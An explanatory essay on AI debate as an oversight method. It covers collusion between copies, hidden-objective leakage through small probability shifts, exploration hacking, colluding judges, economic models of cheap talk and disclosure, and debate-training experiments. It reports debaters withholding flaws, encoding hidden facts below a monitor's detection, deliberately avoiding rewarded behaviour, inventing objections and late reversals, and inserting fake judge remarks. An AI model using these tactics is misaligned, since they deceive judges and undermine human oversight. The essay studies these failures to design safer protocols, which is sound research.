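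Suppose Alice and Bob apply this rule to the exposing game, staying silent when the measured difference is small enough. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always stay silent. If Alice lowers hers to 0.5, the measured difference is between 0.5 and 1.5, so she always exposes Bob's flaw, but he now exposes hers half the time. She receives 0.9 in half of the debates and 0.5 in the rest, an average of 0.7. Mutual silence gives her 0.5 + b, so she gains nothing from this change if b is at least 0.2, and no other threshold would do better. The similarity signal halves the shared benefit needed to sustain silence, but some shared benefit is still necessary.

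Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks on a complex version of the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In 26 runs, two randomly initialised networks that took turns learning the best response to each other generally ended up defecting. This supports the reply that training erodes collusion.

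The result changed when the researchers first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against random opponents. In 26 of 28 runs, the pair then settled into partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 was −2.77, where mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5. Competitive training rarely created cooperation but often preserved some that already existed. The comparison with debate is imperfect because the game rewarded mutual cooperation. In a zero-sum debate, mutual silence earns no extra reward, so training should eliminate it more reliably.

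A debater usually starts as a trained language model, which may already tend to cooperate with similar opponents. Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight defected almost every time. The researchers then gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

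Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at higher scores. Each figure comes from only ten answers. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best choice for themselves, and at high scores they often assumed that a similar player would choose the same action. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

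Some models cooperated in response to a meaningless score. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, but only two of the five they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, recognised that it was uninformative. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

These rates don't predict how often debaters would hide flaws, because a prisoner's dilemma offers both players a gain from cooperating and a zero-sum debate doesn't. They still suggest that a designer should avoid telling debaters that they face a copy. Withholding this information may not prevent cooperation, because three of the nine models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and a debater might recognise its copy's style of argument.

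### Aims that cost no reward

A debater often has several arguments that would win, and it can choose among them for reasons unrelated to winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) represents this by giving the debater a combined objective, Φ + λΨ, where Φ measures success in the debate, Ψ measures success at some latent objective, and λ is the weight the debater gives to Ψ.

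Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and she also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance. An argument based on the bridge's design wins with probability 0.80. One based on years of missed inspections wins with probability 0.79 and achieves her latent objective (Ψ = 1). If λ is 0.05, the first argument is worth 0.80 to her and the second is worth 0.79 + 0.05 = 0.84. She chooses the second, and the judge still reaches the right verdict about the bridge. Training would correct her only slowly, because her choice makes her lose, on average, just one more debate in a hundred.

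Holland and colleagues analyse this in a formal debate about a long computation. At each step, Alice estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1. Bob can challenge any estimate, and the judge then checks it. Alice knows a hidden fact that the judge hasn't asked about, and she shifts every estimate slightly up if the fact is true and slightly down if it is false. If the shift is small enough, Bob can't distinguish it from ordinary sampling error, and Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. Over many steps, however, the bits reveal the fact.

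The information revealed grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift. In the case that gives Alice the most freedom, the theorem covers shifts of up to 1 in 2,400. Ignoring constant factors, she would need about 5.8 million steps of that size to reveal one yes-or-no fact. An ordinary argument gives her many more choices of evidence and wording than this protocol does, but the theorem doesn't measure how much she could convey through them.

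As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a shift that persists over many steps. A constant shift is easier to detect over a long window because sampling errors tend to cancel out. With a window of 10,000 steps, Bob can catch shifts of 1 in 15,000. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her estimates by that much wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more checking, and smaller shifts remain possible.

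Their analysis has one debater with a latent objective facing an honest cross-examiner. If Bob is a copy of Alice and shares her latent objective, he also benefits from the leak. The debaters' rewards sum to 1, but their combined objectives sum to 1 + 2λΨ, which they can increase together. The term λΨ has the same role as b in the exposing game.

The danger depends on what Bob gives up by staying silent. If he could win the debate by catching Alice's shift, he will let it pass only if he values the leak more than the win, and training will reward him whenever he challenges it. But if Alice chooses between two sound arguments about the bridge, Bob may have no winning objection to either. In that case he loses nothing by ignoring her choice, and the reward doesn't train him to do otherwise.

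### Avoiding the behaviour that training would reward

Collusion can survive training even when it lowers reward, if the debaters almost never try the alternative. A model engages in *exploration hacking* when it deliberately avoids behaviour that training would reinforce. Suppose a network trains for 256 steps of 128 debates each, and each of the two debaters in a debate has one chance to expose a certain kind of flaw. If the network exposes the flaw once in 10,000 chances, the 65,536 chances in training will produce about six or seven examples to reinforce. If it does so once in a million, they will probably produce none.

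Brown, Kirch and colleagues built models that resisted training in this way, to see whether debate would correct them. In one experiment, a fixed model answered exam questions and lied about half of them. The researchers had first trained a second model, the critic, to accept the liar's claims about health but criticise other claims normally. They used only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly, so it had the knowledge to catch these lies.

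They then rewarded the critic for correct verdicts but varied how often the judge penalised it for accepting a lie about health. If the judge did so 10% of the time, accepting a lie earned 0.9 on average and rejecting it earned 1. Rejecting the lie always earned more, but the critic learned to do so more slowly when the judge penalised it less often. Even with a perfect judge, the critic's detection rate was only about 74% at the end of training, though still rising. A critic without the earlier training levelled off near 90%.

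The second experiment resembled the full debate game more closely. Two debaters with the same weights received zero-sum rewards and instructions to answer health questions wrongly. Their accuracy on these questions recovered more slowly than on other questions, especially in longer debates.

Brown and colleagues checked whether this was collusion, since every extra turn gave the debaters another chance to support each other's wrong answers. The debaters agreed less often on health questions than on other subjects. They were also bad at hiding their intention to answer wrongly, and judges tended to penalise debates in which the debaters tried to do so.

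Brown and colleagues favour another explanation, which they call generalisation splitting. In their view, the instruction made the model reason differently about health questions, so what it learned from other subjects no longer carried over. Only about 14% of the training questions were about health. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy recovered at the same rate on health questions as on the others. When they removed the instruction instead, training only on other subjects improved the health answers almost as much.

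These experiments used small models on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained in or requested the unwanted behaviour. They show that debate training may be slow to correct a critic that holds back, but they don't show that debaters start holding back on their own. The second experiment also shows that two copies of a model can stay inaccurate under opposed rewards without colluding successfully.

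### Shared blind spots

Two copies can also leave a flaw unmentioned because neither has noticed it. They will miss many of the same errors, just as judges built from similar models tend to make the same mistakes. This looks the same as collusion to the judge, but the debaters are not coordinating and would report the flaw if they saw it.

A developer could distinguish collusion from a blind spot by asking the model about the flaw outside the debate, as Brown and colleagues did when they selected questions for their critic. If the model finds the flaw when asked directly but omits it when debating, it is probably holding back, although it may instead have judged that the flaw would not persuade anyone. If it can't find the flaw in either setting, a blind spot is more likely. A model that consistently hides the flaw would give the same answers as one that can't find it, so the test can support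 a suspicion of collusion but cannot rule it out.

A larger reward for exposing flaws may break up collusion, but it won't make a debater see a flaw it doesn't understand. A different critic could help with both problems if it shares neither the copies' blind spots nor their aims.

### Collusion with the judge

If the judge is also an AI model, it might share the debaters' latent objective. Suppose that three times out of four it ignores an exposed flaw and treats the contest as even. A debater who alone exposes a flaw then wins with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the shared benefit needed to keep two ordinary debaters silent falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Training can't correct this by comparing rewards, because the biased judge sets them.

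The judge might also collude with one debater. Opposed rewards would give the other debater a reason to complain, but only the judge would hear the complaint. Somebody outside the debate therefore has to check a sample of verdicts, ideally on questions whose answers later become known.

A designer could choose a judge much less capable than the debaters, or train it for one narrow task, in the hope that it couldn't take part in a complicated scheme. That makes deliberate collusion less likely but can make honest mistakes more common. In Brown and colleagues' first experiment, weaker judges slowed the critic's recovery without colluding.

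### Checking for untried strategies

A debater that stays silent about a flaw that would win the debate could earn more reward by pointing it out. If a developer could show that no untried strategy would earn a debater significantly more, that would therefore be evidence against this form of collusion. One partial check is to insert objections from people or other models into the debates and see how often they win. If they win often, the debaters have been missing or withholding good objections, and training on these examples would give them a chance to learn to raise them.

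Nobody yet knows how to obtain a full guarantee of this kind. It would also cover only behaviour that lowers a debater's reward. If the judge can't understand a flaw, exposing it brings no reward, so the debaters' silence looks optimal. Alice's choice between two winning arguments about the bridge would also look optimal, whichever she picked.

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) addresses the freedom a model has when many answers are acceptable. A model that writes software, for example, can usually choose among several correct programs. One program with an obscure weakness may do little harm, but thousands of such choices could serve a hidden aim. The paper proposes another zero-sum game, designed so that the model doesn't exploit this freedom at equilibrium.

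The proposal addresses the part of the problem that rewarding correct answers does not, but its guarantee holds at equilibrium, and a developer would still have to show that training reaches one. One test would be to take a model that habitually writes vulnerable code and see whether training it on the game removes the habit. Using one network for both sides would bring back the original worry, since the player meant to block the other's hidden aim might share that aim.

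### Different debaters

Another remedy is to use debaters from different developers. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that designers can readily avoid collusion among AI systems that answer questions, even if the systems are superintelligent. He asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for a completely self-interested system. Diversity is central to his answer, because systems with different knowledge, abilities and roles find it harder to agree on a scheme and to trust each other to keep it.

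The exposing game supports this. If two different models each expect the other to make the same choice with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, the benefit they need to stay silent rises from 0.04 to 0.2. Adding participants may also help, since Kundu and colleagues found that similarity led to much less cooperation in games with more than two players.

The argument is weaker for the usual form of debate, in which only two players talk to each other at length. Different models may also be more alike than they seem. When Kundu and colleagues asked five models from four developers to rate their similarity to one another, the scores were mostly high, even on a test where their answers often differed. Using different models also gives up the equal strength that was the main reason for using copies. If Alice is the stronger model, Bob may be unable to expose her even if he is willing to.

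A designer could also limit what colluding systems can affect. In some search algorithms, for instance, good suggestions speed up the search, but a separate procedure guarantees that the result is correct. Colluding systems that supply only the suggestions can slow the search but can't make it return a wrong answer. Few questions that people want to settle by debate have such a procedure.

### Questioning the debaters separately

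Multi-prover proofs, such as the protocol by Hammond and Adam-Day in which two provers share a reward, work even if the provers agree on a strategy in advance, as long as they can't exchange messages during questioning. Shared weights amount to such a strategy, so in principle this method works with copies of the same model.

Suppose Alice presents a false proof with 20 steps, and the judge asks her isolated copy about one step chosen at random. The copy doesn't know which proof she gave or why the judge is asking. If the copy would contradict her on only one of the 20 steps, the judge has a 5% chance of finding the contradiction. Over 60 such proofs, the judge has about a 95% chance of finding at least one contradiction.

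The method depends on lies producing contradictions that the judge can recognise. A false conclusion in a mathematical proof requires a false step somewhere, but a false story about a holiday can be consistent, and two copies may invent the same details because they have the same weights. If both say that the lodge in Alaska is open from May to September, the judge can't tell whether this is true by questioning them separately, unless the judge can also check the dates.

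Isolation also has to be complete. The protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse uses independent copies of the debaters to draw random numbers. It adds one number from each side so that neither can control the total, which is random as long as one of the two numbers is. Copies that chose their numbers by the same hidden rule could make the total predictable without exchanging messages during the debate, so the random numbers should come from a source outside the network.

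Debaters can't be fully isolated in an ordinary debate, because Bob can't answer an argument he hasn't heard. But a judge could let Alice and Bob debate openly, then check their claims by questioning a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the transcript. If the debaters can read each other's activations to catch lies, the designer would have to keep those activations from the fresh copy so that it stays isolated from the debate.

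## Whether speakers with opposed interests reveal more than speakers with shared ones

Supporters of opposed rewards expect each debater to tell the judge what the other leaves out. Critics expect debaters who want to win to mislead the judge, each in a different direction. Economists have studied the same disagreement since the 1980s, with lobbyists, lawyers and expert advisers in place of AI debaters. In their models, the answer depends largely on whether the judge can check what the speakers say. *Cheap talk* is a statement that a speaker can make freely and nobody can check, such as a witness's account of a private conversation. *Disclosure* concerns facts that a speaker can hide but can't forge, such as a signed contract.

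### Statements nobody can check

Suppose a judge has to decide whether the lodge in Alaska is open, and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is. Alice and Bob both know the answer. Alice wins if the judge says "open", and Bob wins if the judge says "closed".

If both debaters choose their statements by tossing a coin, the judge learns nothing from them, so the judge ignores them and says "open", which is right 60% of the time. Since the judge is ignoring them, neither debater gains by saying something else. The result is a Nash equilibrium of the kind economists call a *babbling equilibrium*. Krishna and Morgan (1999) note in *A Model of Expertise* that their model of two biased advisers always has one.

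Babbling can occur even when everyone has the same interests. Suppose Alice, Bob and the judge each receive 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. If the debaters choose what to say by tossing coins and the judge ignores them, Alice gains nothing by telling the truth, because the verdict stays the same. All three would prefer an equilibrium in which the debaters tell the truth and the judge believes them, but none of them can reach it by changing strategy alone.

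Debaters with shared interests also have a truthful equilibrium, whereas opposed debaters in this example have no informative one. Whatever rule the judge uses to turn statements into a verdict, Alice and Bob are playing a zero-sum game with a single value v, the probability that the judge says "open". The debaters can make the same statements, and want the same verdicts, whether the lodge is open or closed, so v is the same in both cases. A judge who is equally likely to say "open" in either case can't be right more than 60% of the time.

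*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* uses the babbling equilibrium to prove that competitive debate is not guaranteed to improve on what the judge already knew. But the paper compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best one of collaborative debate, its own proposal, in which debaters concede each other's correct points.

### Advisers who exaggerate

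Most advisers share some of the judge's interests. Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and an adviser, Alice, always wants 10 more than the right amount. If the judge took Alice's figures at face value, Alice would add 10 to each one. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a judge can still believe an adviser like this about rough categories. Alice can say whether the right budget is below or above 30, and the judge then sets 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If the right budget is exactly 30, Alice wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. She prefers 15 when the right budget is below 30 and 65 when it is above 30, so she has no reason to lie. With a bias of 10, the judge cannot learn more than this in any equilibrium.

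Krishna and Morgan add a second adviser, who hears the first one's advice before speaking. If both advisers want too large a budget, the judge does no better by consulting both than by consulting only the less biased one. If one wants too much and the other too little, consulting both helps, and they may reveal the exact figure over part of the range even when each would reveal nothing if consulted alone. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a chance for rebuttal can lead opposed advisers to reveal everything.

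That argument for debate applies only to advisers with moderate biases. In the 1999 version, two extremists reveal nothing, whether the judge consults them separately or together. A debater rewarded only for winning resembles an extremist, because the same verdict earns it the reward whatever the truth is.

The result for advisers with the same bias also depends on their speaking in turn. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) proves that such advisers can reveal everything if they report separately. The judge believes the lower figure, so if the right budget is 50 and Bob says so, Alice can't raise the budget by saying 60.

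However, both advisers could say 60 to a judge who trusts this rule, and the judge would then overspend by 10. Two copies of one model might well coordinate in this way. Honest mistakes are also a problem, because when one of two truthful advisers has misread the figures, the judge has no particular reason to believe the lower number. Battaglini argues in a 1999 draft on multiple advisers that when the question concerns a single quantity, even a tiny chance of such errors rules out any fully revealing equilibrium.

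### Questions with several parts

Cheap talk can reveal more if the advisers are biased about different things. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that when a decision has several dimensions, two or more advisers can almost always reveal everything they know in equilibrium, however large their conflict with the judge.

Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate the method with a government that must divide a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education but has no bias between the military and healthcare. A right-wing analyst wants too much for the military but has no bias between education and healthcare. The government uses the right-wing analyst's report to set the education budget and the left-wing analyst's report to set the military budget, and healthcare gets the rest. The left-wing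 analyst can then only move money between the military and healthcare, and the right-wing analyst can only move it between education and healthcare. Each wants the same split as the government between the two budgets they can affect, so both report honestly.

For each adviser, the method finds a part of the question on which the adviser and the judge agree. Battaglini's draft requires the advisers' biases to point in different but not exactly opposite directions. Strictly opposed debaters fail this condition, since anything that helps one hurts the other. The theorem therefore supports giving debaters partly opposed interests.

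It also needs room for extreme answers. Suppose the right budget is 30 for education, 40 for the military and 30 for healthcare. If the right-wing analyst says 70 for education and the other analyst truthfully says 40 for the military, the two reports add up to 110 out of 100. The government knows that somebody has lied but not who, and its response might give the liar what he wanted. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when the range of possible answers is bounded in this way, full honesty is still possible if the biases are small, but not if they are large and point in sufficiently different directions.

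### Facts that can be hidden but not forged

When the US House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, supporters of tighter rules presented a great deal of evidence about health and the environment but said almost nothing about jobs. Their opponents, including the car industry, talked almost only about jobs. Legislators therefore heard about both subjects, and Battaglini's draft cites the debate as a case where biased experts still conveyed a good deal of information.

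Suppose five facts bear on whether a plan is better than the alternative, and they count +3, +2, −4, −1 and +1. The true total is +1, so the plan is slightly better. Alice wants the total to look high, so she shows the judge +3, +2 and +1. Bob wants it to look low, so he shows −4 and −1. The judge adds up everything and gets +1, although both debaters were selective. If Bob also wants a high total, neither debater mentions the negative facts and the judge gets +6.

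Speakers who both want the right verdict would also reveal all five facts, so the example shows only that speakers with opposed interests reveal more than speakers who share a bias. A designer who rewards both debaters for pleasing the judge risks giving them such a bias.

Kovařík and Carey analyse evidence of this kind in their model of debate. If the facts are independent pieces of evidence, each one moves the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true) by a fixed amount, so the judge can add these amounts. Suppose one point doubles the odds and the judge starts undecided. A total of +1 then gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67% confidence in the plan, and a total of +6 gives 64 to 1, or over 98%.

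Each debater does best by using its strongest facts, so a short debate can lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. With one fact each, the judge hears +3 and −4, for a total of −1. With two each, the total is 0. With three each, Bob runs out of damaging facts, and the judge reaches the true total of +1. The error at any point is the difference between the points each debater has left. After one fact each, Alice has 3 points left and Bob has 1, so the judge's total is 2 too low.

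If debaters show their strongest facts first, the judge can also tell when to stop. Suppose Alice's last fact was worth 2 and she has one turn left. She can add at most 2 more, so if she trails by more than 2, the rest of the debate won't change who wins.

### A sceptical judge

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask whether competition between speakers who can prove what they say brings out all the relevant information. They find that a sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competition. For an unsophisticated judge, competition is generally not enough, but it can be if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

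A sophisticated judge assumes that any fact a speaker withholds is as bad for the speaker's case as it could be. Suppose the judge knows that there are five facts, that each is worth between −5 and +5, and that Alice can show any of them and wants a high total. If she shows only +3, +2 and +1, the judge counts the two missing facts as −5 each and arrives at 6 − 10 = −4. Showing the −1 raises the judge's total to 0, and showing the −4 as well raises it to +1, so Alice reveals everything even without an opponent.

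But the judge needed to know how many facts there were, how bad they could be, what Alice knew and what she wanted. A judge who thought there were only three facts would have accepted +6. A judge who wrongly expected seven would have put the total at 1 − 10 = −9 even if Alice had disclosed everything. A sceptical judge also penalises a speaker who is silent out of ignorance, since the judge can't tell ignorance from concealment.

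If Bob argues against Alice, the judge can get the right total without knowing any of these things, by adding up what the debaters show. But Bob has to know the facts that Alice would prefer to hide. If only Alice knows about the −4, she shows +6, Bob shows −1, and the judge gets +5.

### Speakers who decide what evidence to produce

Debaters sometimes gather new evidence, and may choose which test to run, which source to look up or which part of a program to examine. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) studies speakers who don't yet know the truth and choose what evidence to produce about it.

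Suppose a judge has to approve or reject 100 plans, of which 30 are sound, and approves any plan that is at least 50% likely to be sound. Alice wants as many approvals as possible. She chooses a test that passes all 30 sound plans and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. Half of the plans that pass are sound, so the judge approves all 60.

If Bob wants rejections, he can add a test that identifies one of the sound plans for certain. Of the other 59 plans that passed, 29 are sound, which is slightly under half, so the judge rejects them all. Alice then gains by adding a test that identifies one unsound plan among those 59, because that leaves 29 sound plans out of 58 and the judge approves them again. One of them can always gain from another test until the judge can tell every sound plan from every unsound one and approves exactly 30. If Bob also wanted approvals, he would have no reason to add a test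 after Alice's first one, and the judge would approve 60.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this result. If some speakers have opposed interests, and their rewards depend on the judge's beliefs in a sufficiently nonlinear way, the speakers reveal everything in every equilibrium in which nobody randomises. One opposed pair is enough, whatever the other speakers want, because no speaker can erase evidence that another has produced. In the three-debater contest, by contrast, two debaters can ally against the third and drown out a true answer.

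The condition about nonlinear rewards matters for how a designer scores debates. In the example, the judge either approves or rejects each plan, so a small change in the judge's belief can make a large difference to Alice. If her reward were the judge's probability that a plan is sound, she could not expect any test to raise or lower it, because good and bad results would balance out. Alice and Bob would then have no reason to produce evidence before they knew which of them it would favor, even though their rewards were opposed.

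The speakers in these examples can't suppress the result of a test they have chosen. Kamenica (2019) reports that they would reveal the same information in equilibrium if they publicly chose how much to find out and then decided which of their verifiable findings to disclose.

The freedom to choose any test matters more. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can either increase or reduce the information that speakers reveal. Competition can't reduce that information if each speaker can bring about any more informative result on its own, whatever the others produce. A debater who has a word limit or lacks the skill to carry out the decisive test doesn't meet this condition.

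*On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (Fei Li and Peter Norman, 2018) gives counterexamples in which adding a speaker reduces the information revealed. This can happen when speakers take turns, when they randomise, or when a speaker can't correlate its evidence with another's as closely as it likes. For instance, when speakers take turns, the first may choose not to produce evidence that would prompt the next to produce more. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to debate, because debaters usually take turns and language models usually choose their words partly at random.

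### Two advocates or one investigator

Producing evidence also takes effort. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue in *Advocates* (1999) that motivating two partisans can be cheaper than motivating one neutral investigator if pay can depend only on the decision.

Suppose a policy could change in either of two directions. Searching for evidence for one direction costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. The judge changes the policy only if there is evidence for exactly one direction. An investigator who receives a bonus whenever the policy changes earns it 40% of the time by searching on one side. Searching on both sides raises this only to 48%, because the policy stays the same if the investigator finds evidence for both. The bonus has to be at least 12.5 to make the second search worthwhile, so the designer pays at least 6 on average for two searches that cost 2 in total.

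Suppose two advocates each receive a bonus when the policy moves their way. An advocate who searches earns it 24% of the time, and one who doesn't search never earns it. A bonus of about 4.17 is enough to make each advocate search, so the designer pays 2 on average for the same two searches. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to do both.

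If the neutral investigator finds evidence for both sides, it might also hide one piece to collect the bonus. An advocate can't gain by hiding evidence for its own side, and the opposing advocate is looking for evidence for the other side.

Two advocates lose some of their advantage over a single investigator if the judge can recognise useful evidence and reward it directly, because one investigator could then earn separate rewards for evidence on each side. Debate is closer to Dewatripont and Tirole's assumption that rewards depend on the decision, since the debaters' rewards usually depend on which of them the judge names as the winner.

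### When the judge is much weaker than the debaters

Opposed interests do little good if the judge can't recognise a true statement or a successful objection. Kovařík and Carey assume a judge who can check any basic fact, but only one per debate. One check is enough to keep their debaters from lying, because an opponent will point out a lie and the judge can then check it and punish the liar. The opponent in effect turns cheap talk into disclosure by showing the judge which fact to check.

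How well opposed interests deter lying depends on how often the judge recognises a lie that the opponent points out. Suppose Alice wins 50% of the time if she is honest and 80% of the time if she tells a lie that the judge believes. Bob points out the lie, and the judge recognises it with probability r, in which case Alice loses. If she lies, Alice then wins with probability 0.8(1 − r), which is more than 0.5 whenever r is below 0.375.

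Bob can also accuse Alice of lying when she has told the truth. If the judge wrongly upholds 30% of those accusations, her chance of winning by being honest falls to 35%, and lying gives her a better chance unless r is above about 0.56. If the judge upholds true and false accusations equally often, lying always gives her a better chance. Bob's criticism is then cheap talk as well, and having an opponent no longer gives Alice a reason to be honest.

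A judge who can recognise every fact may still run out of time to use them. Kovařík and Carey describe debates in which one debater stalls by raising true facts that look damaging until the other explains them. For example, Bob might say that the lodge lost its licence in March, and Alice would have to use a turn to explain that it got the licence back in April. If each debater has three turns and Bob knows three such facts, Alice spends the whole debate answering him and never makes her own case. Some of these facts could take several turns to explain, and then Bob wins even though everything the judge heard was true.

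Making both debaters more capable helps each find what the other has left out, but it doesn't help the judge understand what they find, and stronger debaters may raise points that are harder to check. When the judge is much weaker than the debaters, the assumption most likely to fail is therefore that the judge will correctly weigh the facts that debaters reveal.

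## What training does to competitive and collaborative debaters

A debater that only follows a prompt doesn't adapt to its judge. Suppose a trick fools the judge 90% of the time, but a model uses it in only one argument in a hundred. In an experiment with prompted debaters, the trick would change fewer than 1% of verdicts, and the researchers might never notice it. Reinforcement learning would make the model more likely to use the trick after each win, until it appeared in almost every debate. A protocol can therefore help a judge when debaters only follow prompts, but stop helping once a developer trains them on the protocol's reward.

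The same could happen to collaborative debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* tested it with prompted models. Researchers know much more about how competitive debaters go wrong because they have trained them several times since 2023.

### A critic that learned to attack every solution

In 2026, researchers trained models in a game they call propose-critique-decide. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and the judge decides whether it is valid. In the longer version, Alice replies and Bob speaks once more. The researchers preferred this game to a contest between two solutions because debaters who are free to choose their answers often give the same one and then argue about irrelevant details.

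Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice in two other ways, one using a form of consultancy and the other rewarding her for matching the known answer. They expected consultancy to do worst and the known-answer reward to do best.

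Alice's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, final accuracy under both versions of debate was between the results for consultancy and training on known answers. With a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, all the methods did about equally well. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic could add little.

Meanwhile, the Llama judge's verdicts got worse. After about 50 training steps of the longer debate, it began to reject more and more correct solutions. Bob had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language. He had also learned to say that the solution looked correct in his first turn, then call it incorrect in his last, when Alice could no longer answer. The Qwen judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

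Alice can improve even when the judge rejects most of her correct solutions, because training compares her solutions with each other. The researchers ran eight debates on each problem and scored each solution against the average of the eight. Suppose Bob's attacks cut the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 60% to 10%. A correct solution still scores 0.2 higher than a wrong one on average, down from 0.3, so Alice still learns to write correct solutions. If Bob could get every solution rejected, the difference would disappear and she would learn nothing.

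A developer who only wanted Alice's solutions might therefore tolerate a dishonest Bob. But in self-play the same model learns both roles, and these runs don't show whether a model that learns to invent objections in debates also invents them outside debates.

The published curves come from a single random seed and one set of problems. The researchers also put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and they don't claim to have shown that debate is better.

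They suggest two fixes. One is a large penalty for Bob whenever Alice can show that his criticism is spurious, but the same judge has to decide what is spurious. Suppose a win is worth 1, the penalty is 3, and the judge wrongly condemns 20% of sound criticisms. Bob would then lose 0.6 on average by raising a sound criticism, so he would keep quiet about a real flaw even if pointing it out raised his chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.7. The other fix is to have both debaters make their final statements at the same time. Bob could no longer tailor his last speech to Alice's, but he could still make a new charge that she had no chance to answer, unless the rules also barred new charges in the final round. The researchers don't know whether such fixes would together make the game robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

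### Harder problems and shorter criticisms

Kenton and colleagues think the other team had to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) in those runs because the starting model was already too good at the MATH problems. In their 2026 experiment, they used harder problems and a more capable model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Alice gave a solution, Bob criticised it once, and the judge voted. The researchers used the known answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching them.

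Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when she trained without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when she trained on known answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had a higher peak than training without a critic, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They had three training runs without a critic and four with one.

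They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic and declined without one. A developer without known answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

When Alice trained without a critic, she learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or Bob into her solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't develop this habit when she trained with Bob, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

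The good result depended on limiting Bob's criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his criticisms grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. However, the word limit also prevents Bob from explaining a flaw that takes 300 words to explain.

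They also had versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training play each other. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and Alice about 40% of the way through. They saw no clear sign of the cycling that can occur in zero-sum games.

### A reward overrides the prompt

In most of these runs, Bob was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and treats misleading the judge as a failure. Early in training he often conceded. But his reward was the share of votes that Alice lost, and by late in training he rarely conceded and instead quibbled over the wording of problems. A Bob prompted to find the strongest evidence against Alice ended up behaving the same way.

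Training also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. With that instruction in her prompt, Alice's accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak. She followed the instruction at first, and once wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. They call the test mild because a model that had learned to mislead might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to.

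Prompts that ask debaters to collaborate would probably lose their effect, as the Honest Broker prompt did, if a developer then trained the debaters on a reward that set them against each other. Collaboration lasts through training only if it is rewarded.

### How much a trained opponent adds

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first positive result for debate training. A 2023 attempt had found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo tuned on human verdicts, could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. For each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches, estimated how confident each would leave the judge at the end of the debate, and trained the model to prefer the better one.

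Training the debaters made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge became more persuasive without making it more accurate. The fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before this training, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer, though the consultants' figure varied a lot. The debaters' skills also carried over better to a judge they had not trained against. Across stages of training, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

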